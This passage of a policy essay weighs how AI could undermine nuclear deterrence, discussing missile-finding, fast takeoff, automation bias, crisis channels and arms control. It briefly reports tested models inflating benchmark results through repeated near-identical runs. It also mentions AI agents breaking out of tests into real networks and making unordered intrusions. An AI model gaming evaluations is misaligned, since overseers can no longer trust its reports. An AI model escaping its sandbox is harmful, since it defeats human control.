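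The hardest case for Lalwani and Winter-Levy is a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Lalwani said this "could really change the calculus" and that governments should take it seriously even if they think it unlikely. Winter-Levy expected some limits to remain, because AI would still have to obey the laws of physics and armed forces would need time to test new systems and rewrite their plans. He also mentioned RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that some of the problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy wasn't sure he would go that far.

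Slow institutions hold back the defender as well as the attacker, and Winter-Levy himself gave bureaucracy as a reason a threatened state might respond too late. An intelligence agency could also adopt better software for reading satellite images much sooner than a country could build a missile shield, so the delay he expects would protect rivals least against the advances that are hardest to see.

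Both sides can draw on recent measurements of automated AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. They used eight research tasks, had a separate AI write all the code, and compared each model with the best human expert on each task, from a group of 24. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

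That change would make a short lead more valuable. If ability doubles every 14 months, a country seven months ahead has an advantage of about 1.4 to one. If it doubles every three months, the same lead gives an advantage of about five to one. The calculation assumes that the new trend continues and applies to all AI research, and the evidence for that is mixed. In the same tests, the quality of the models' final results showed no acceleration and doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the tasks so that researchers could check results quickly.

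In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) gave models the broader task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs and benefiting from random variation. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

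Both studies tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 scored above the human experts in *TasteVal*, though with a wide margin of error. In the Epoch test, both models seemed to have prior knowledge of the human method, but neither fully matched it. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and stopped after several failed experiments. The difference between Fable 5.1's two results probably reflects the tasks more than the model. Choosing good experiments for a well-defined problem is only part of research, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise warns against inferring too much from tasks with easily checked answers.

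The recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja describe had therefore not begun in these tests, but one of its ingredients was improving very quickly. Even complete recursion would not by itself produce submarines or interceptors. Pimpale notes that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace of weapons research, and that production and rocket launches would limit how soon a shield was ready. Rivals would have the least time to respond to software-only advances, such as better intelligence analysis or cyberattacks on nuclear command and control.

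### From disarming a rival to dominating it

The two sides also differ on what counts as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. In his longer article, Pimpale says a state has one once it can disable every other nuclear arsenal without suffering unacceptable damage. Lalwani treats that as an open question, and Winter-Levy complained to 80,000 Hours that the phrase conflates several different things.

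Lalwani doubted that a president would trust an AI system to have found every Chinese weapon. To be certain of the locations, the president would also have to be certain that the system had detected every deception. She cited Geist's argument that AI could help militaries deceive their enemies, which would offset some of the gains in detection.

The rival's leaders would also be uncertain whether their weapons could survive, and might make concessions to avoid finding out. Pimpale thinks a country that built up openly might get its way without firing anything. He expects the weaker side to accept a harsh treaty, perhaps giving up access to minerals and markets or its claims in space, because the terms would be worse a few years later. A president who would never order the strike could still benefit from a rival's fear of it. But the rival might doubt that any president would give the order,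 and then the contest would again depend on resolve.

When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy cites this as a historical example of restraint and attributes it partly to moral and political limits on what leaders were willing to do. The example shows that a government may decline to use an overwhelming weapon. It is weaker evidence of how a country would act if it could disarm all its rivals, because the American stockpile was small for most of those years (about 50 bombs in 1948) and the Soviet army was strong enough to threaten Western Europe. The monopoly didn't make the Soviet Union obedient either, since Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, a year before the first Soviet nuclear test.

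Winter-Levy also pointed out that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. These defeats are good evidence that technology alone could not give one country complete control of another. An occupier needs people to cooperate, or at least to stop fighting, and better sensors do not guarantee that. But a country that had disarmed Russia or China might want much less, such as a change of policy on Taiwan. It could threaten the government directly, without having to pacify the population. Neither war tested a threat of that kind, and the United States did not use nuclear weapons in either.

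Japan in 1945 is a closer parallel in some respects. It surrendered to the only country with nuclear weapons and accepted occupation. By then it had lost most of its navy, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it, so historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender.

Goldstein and Salib are less doubtful than Lalwani that disarming rivals would bring power. They write that a country left with the only working nuclear arsenal could dictate terms to the rest of the world, demand tribute or annex territory. But they object that everyone, including the eventual winner, would be in danger before that point. A country that expected to lose its deterrent might let more people authorise a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. It might even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile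 shield could stop. That would risk a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate that would harm its enemy too. Pimpale regards threats to spread fallout from a country's own soil as a last resort, because its own people would suffer most and other countries would probably punish it for the threat.

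## Dangers that remain if deterrence holds, and what the authors recommend

Goldstein and Salib describe desperate measures that a government might take if it were about to lose its deterrent. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry that a government might take similar steps because it wrongly believes this is about to happen. AI could then make nuclear war more likely even if no AI system ever found a submarine.

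### From doubt to accidents

Winter-Levy and Lalwani say a state that thinks an AI-equipped rival can find its missiles might build more warheads, put more of them on mobile launchers and drive the launchers faster. It might also give crews more authority to fire on their own, so that they depend less on long-range messages the rival could intercept. A state that fears its command network won't deliver the order to retaliate might cut the number of steps between an alarm and a launch.

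Their claim that all of these steps make escalation and accidental launch more likely seems too sweeping. More warheads on more trucks cost money and alarm rivals, but a government with a larger hidden force can also wait more safely when a warning is ambiguous. Driving a missile faster makes a road accident more likely, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, but a road accident is unlikely to start a war. The most dangerous steps change who can fire and how quickly.

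If a country let 100 crews fire without an order from the capital, and each crew had a one in 10,000 chance per year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 1% a year, or 26% over 30 years. Having many hidden weapons makes a splendid first strike very hard, but giving more crews the authority to launch also creates more chances for a mistake. The error rate in this example is invented, and a country might delegate authority only during a crisis. That would shorten the period of risk but concentrate it when crews are most frightened.

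Shorter decision times leave fewer chances to catch an error. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls the night in 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. A procedure with fewer steps might not have included an officer to assess the warning.

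The rival sees more warheads and quicker launch procedures but can't be sure they are only for retaliation, so it prepares in turn. Winter-Levy calls this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe. Even if every state keeps its ability to retaliate, he says, the result is "a very destabilising, potentially scary world".

Pimpale disagrees with him about whether AI could disarm a major power but agrees about this danger. Pimpale writes that if governments merely believe AI may weaken their deterrents, they will have reason to expand their arsenals, target each other's satellites, AI companies and chip industries, and rely more on launch on warning, which means retaliating on sensor data before any warhead has landed.

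Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the risk is greatest in countries with less money and less experience managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan. Missiles take only minutes to travel between the two, so neither has much decision time to lose. When they fought for several days in May 2025, the conflict escalated quickly to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

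Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, warns in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that autonomous weapons with AI-made targeting plans could hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke retaliation. He writes that India launched such an attack in that war. The conflict is good evidence that the two countries can escalate quickly, but it doesn't show that fear of AI has changed how either would launch its weapons. Horowitz thinks militaries are too early in bringing AI into nuclear forces for anyone to measure its effect on stability.

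### Overrating a rival's AI and overrating one's own

Horowitz, a political scientist who directs Perry World House and worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, offers a theory of when the danger should be greatest. He compares how well a technology works with how well its users think it works. Early on, excited users overrate it and fall into automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over their own judgement. After some failures, they may underrate it even as it improves, which he calls a trust gap. With enough experience, their beliefs come to match how well it works, which he calls calibration.

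The evidence for automation bias comes from outside the nuclear field. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people performed a monitoring task, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, completely reliable indicators. At a missile warning post, an operator who followed mistaken advice in this way could report an attack that the radars do not show.

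Too little trust can also be dangerous, because officers might ignore an algorithm that has correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz cites the American Civil War, when leading Union generals stuck with muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loaders were already mature.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry mainly that a state will overrate its rival's AI, while Horowitz worries mainly that a state will overrate its own. The two mistakes could compound each other. A government convinced that its enemy can find its launchers has a motive to automate its warning system, and if it also trusts the software too much, it may act on a false alarm.

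Horowitz expects states to take more of this risk when they are less confident in their second strike. A country that feels secure can leave AI out of its launch decisions, but automation may be more attractive to one that feels vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, he suggests. Autocrats have another reason to automate, since it reduces the number of soldiers whose loyalty they need.

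He is less worried than Winter-Levy and Lalwani about governments giving up control. He writes that militaries want to control their most destructive weapons, and that many of the frightening scenarios require them to act against that wish. Faster detection could also give a leader more time to think. This is more reassuring about the United States, which promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, than about a state that expects to lose its leadership in the first minutes of a war.

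The framework is hard to apply while events are under way, because a military that overrates its AI will believe it is well calibrated. AI companies also replace their models every few months, so experience with one system may be of little use in judging the next. Horowitz's main remedy is training. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it.

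### Expertise, reviews and rhetoric

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that some policies are "no-regrets moves", worth making however AI develops. She recommended including AI experts in nuclear policy, reviewing nuclear systems for weaknesses, taking care with talk of an AI race, and keeping crisis channels open while pursuing arms control. When Rodriguez asked about fast takeoff, Lalwani also recommended taking the possibility seriously and monitoring it, and hiring people who understand AI. The essay recommends hiring AI experts without tying it to fast takeoff, and it is hard to think of a scenario in which that would be a mistake.

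The case for bringing AI and nuclear experts together is that people who build AI know what is coming but not how submarines hide or who can order a launch, while nuclear planners understand those things but not where AI is heading. In December 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the authors' employer, the Carnegie Endowment, funded a two-year programme to address this. According to the foundation's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* (2025), most nuclear experts in civil society and academia lack the technical fluency to judge how AI will affect deterrence. There is no evidence that the essay prompted the grant.

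The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists 26 participants, chosen from more than 100 applicants. They include staff from the Pentagon's Joint Staff, the State and Energy departments, NATO and the national laboratories. The group spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area. Afterward, in *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy called for shared literacy between AI developers and nuclear policymakers.

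In July 2026 a panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems also brought together Kimball, a Carnegie Endowment scholar and a representative of OpenAI. These efforts are a start, and some participants brief senior generals. But Lalwani asked for AI experts inside the policy process, and a course for nuclear officials doesn't guarantee that any AI experts will take part when a government revises its war plans.

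Her proposed reviews would look for flaws that advanced AI could exploit, above all in computer networks. They address the route to a disarming strike that Winter-Levy found hardest to assess. If Horowitz is right that secure states take fewer risks, fixing these flaws would also make states less tempted to delegate or automate. By the same logic, the United States should want Russia's and China's networks to be secure too, though it is unlikely to help secure them. Horowitz mentions one possible exception, a modern equivalent of the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Sharing such technology could improve safety without improving anyone's ability to attack, but he concedes that it is unclear how this would work for AI.

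Monitoring for fast takeoff is the least developed recommendation. In their essay, Lalwani and Winter-Levy ask security experts to watch continually for rapid gains in competitors' AI, and Lalwani said governments could act to reduce the risks if a takeoff seemed near. Neither named a measurement that should trigger action or said what the first step would be. If a takeoff took only weeks, a government would need to decide both beforehand.

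They advise restraint in rhetoric because, if American officials say that AI will produce a wonder weapon, Russian and Chinese planners may prepare for one whether or not it is possible. Such restraint has no drawbacks, but it can't do much about fears raised by hardware. In January 2025, seven months before the essay appeared, President Trump announced the missile defence plan now called Golden Dome. Pimpale compares it to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s idea for interceptors stationed in space. Russia and China have reason to prepare for such a system even if they doubt it will work, since they would need years to expand their arsenals if it did.

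Some recent build-ups have causes other than AI, though. Perry World House attributes American concern about the size of the US arsenal to China's nuclear expansion, and France's plan for more warheads to the security of other European states.

### Crisis channels and arms control in 2026

A crisis channel lets a government explain an accident before its rival treats it as an attack. This matters more now that AI agents have broken out of tests and into real networks. If an American agent entered a Chinese military system, Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Horowitz notes how hard it is to show that a software mishap was an accident. He proposes an agreement to share information about autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement, which he credits with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict.

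China and the United States have made some progress. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported in September that the two countries would create a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

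Kimball considers human control necessary but insufficient. A commander under pressure might choose from options that an algorithm generated, which would satisfy the requirement for human control but still leave much of the judgement to the algorithm.

Arms control has gone badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides negotiated. In May the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Perry World House blames the war in Ukraine and American concern about China for the failure to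 replace New START, so AI was not the main obstacle.

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), sets no timetable and does not mention AI. According to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that there were no grounds to speak of starting a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with Washington alone or among all three countries.

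Winter-Levy and Lalwani want arms control dialogues, rather than a new treaty, to strengthen the ethical, political and legal constraints on a first strike, and the Shenzhen promise could become one. Perry World House thinks AI may be an easier place to start than warhead numbers, and in November it launched a project to develop proposals that Beijing might accept. It argues that an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years despite rapid changes in AI, because militaries absorb technology slowly. This argument is weaker for intelligence software.

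### Why a leader might accept limits

Pimpale's main objection to arms control is that the leading country has no incentive to sign a treaty that helps only the country behind it, though a treaty could in principle cap satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. In his view, traditional arms control has worked only where it burdened both sides equally. Trump describes a similar problem with warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), he says that Beijing responds to requests to stop building by asking whether he will give up 2,000 weapons.

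Winter-Levy and Lalwani don't address this objection directly, but their reasoning suggests a reply. If an AI lead can't disarm Russia or China, the leader gives up little by accepting limits on trying. Limits could also make a frightened Russian crew less likely to launch by mistake and kill Americans. The United States keeps more of its warheads at sea than its rivals do, so it might benefit most from limits on ocean surveillance and could offer limits on interceptors in return.

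This reply would persuade only a leader who already shares their doubts about a disarming strike. A leader who agrees with Pimpale would be giving up a chance at primacy, and one who supports damage limitation would lose a partial advantage worth having. The history of missile defence supports this. The United States accepted strict limits in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, when a nationwide defence against Soviet missiles looked futile, and withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller arsenals.

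A government can hire experts, review its networks and choose its words carefully, as the authors also recommend, without anyone else's consent. Agreements need that consent and also some way to check compliance. Horowitz notes that an observer can't directly see how autonomous a weapon is, and that Washington may fear that openness would help China make its own AI more reliable. A treaty would be easier to enforce on satellites and interceptors, which other countries can count, than on software.
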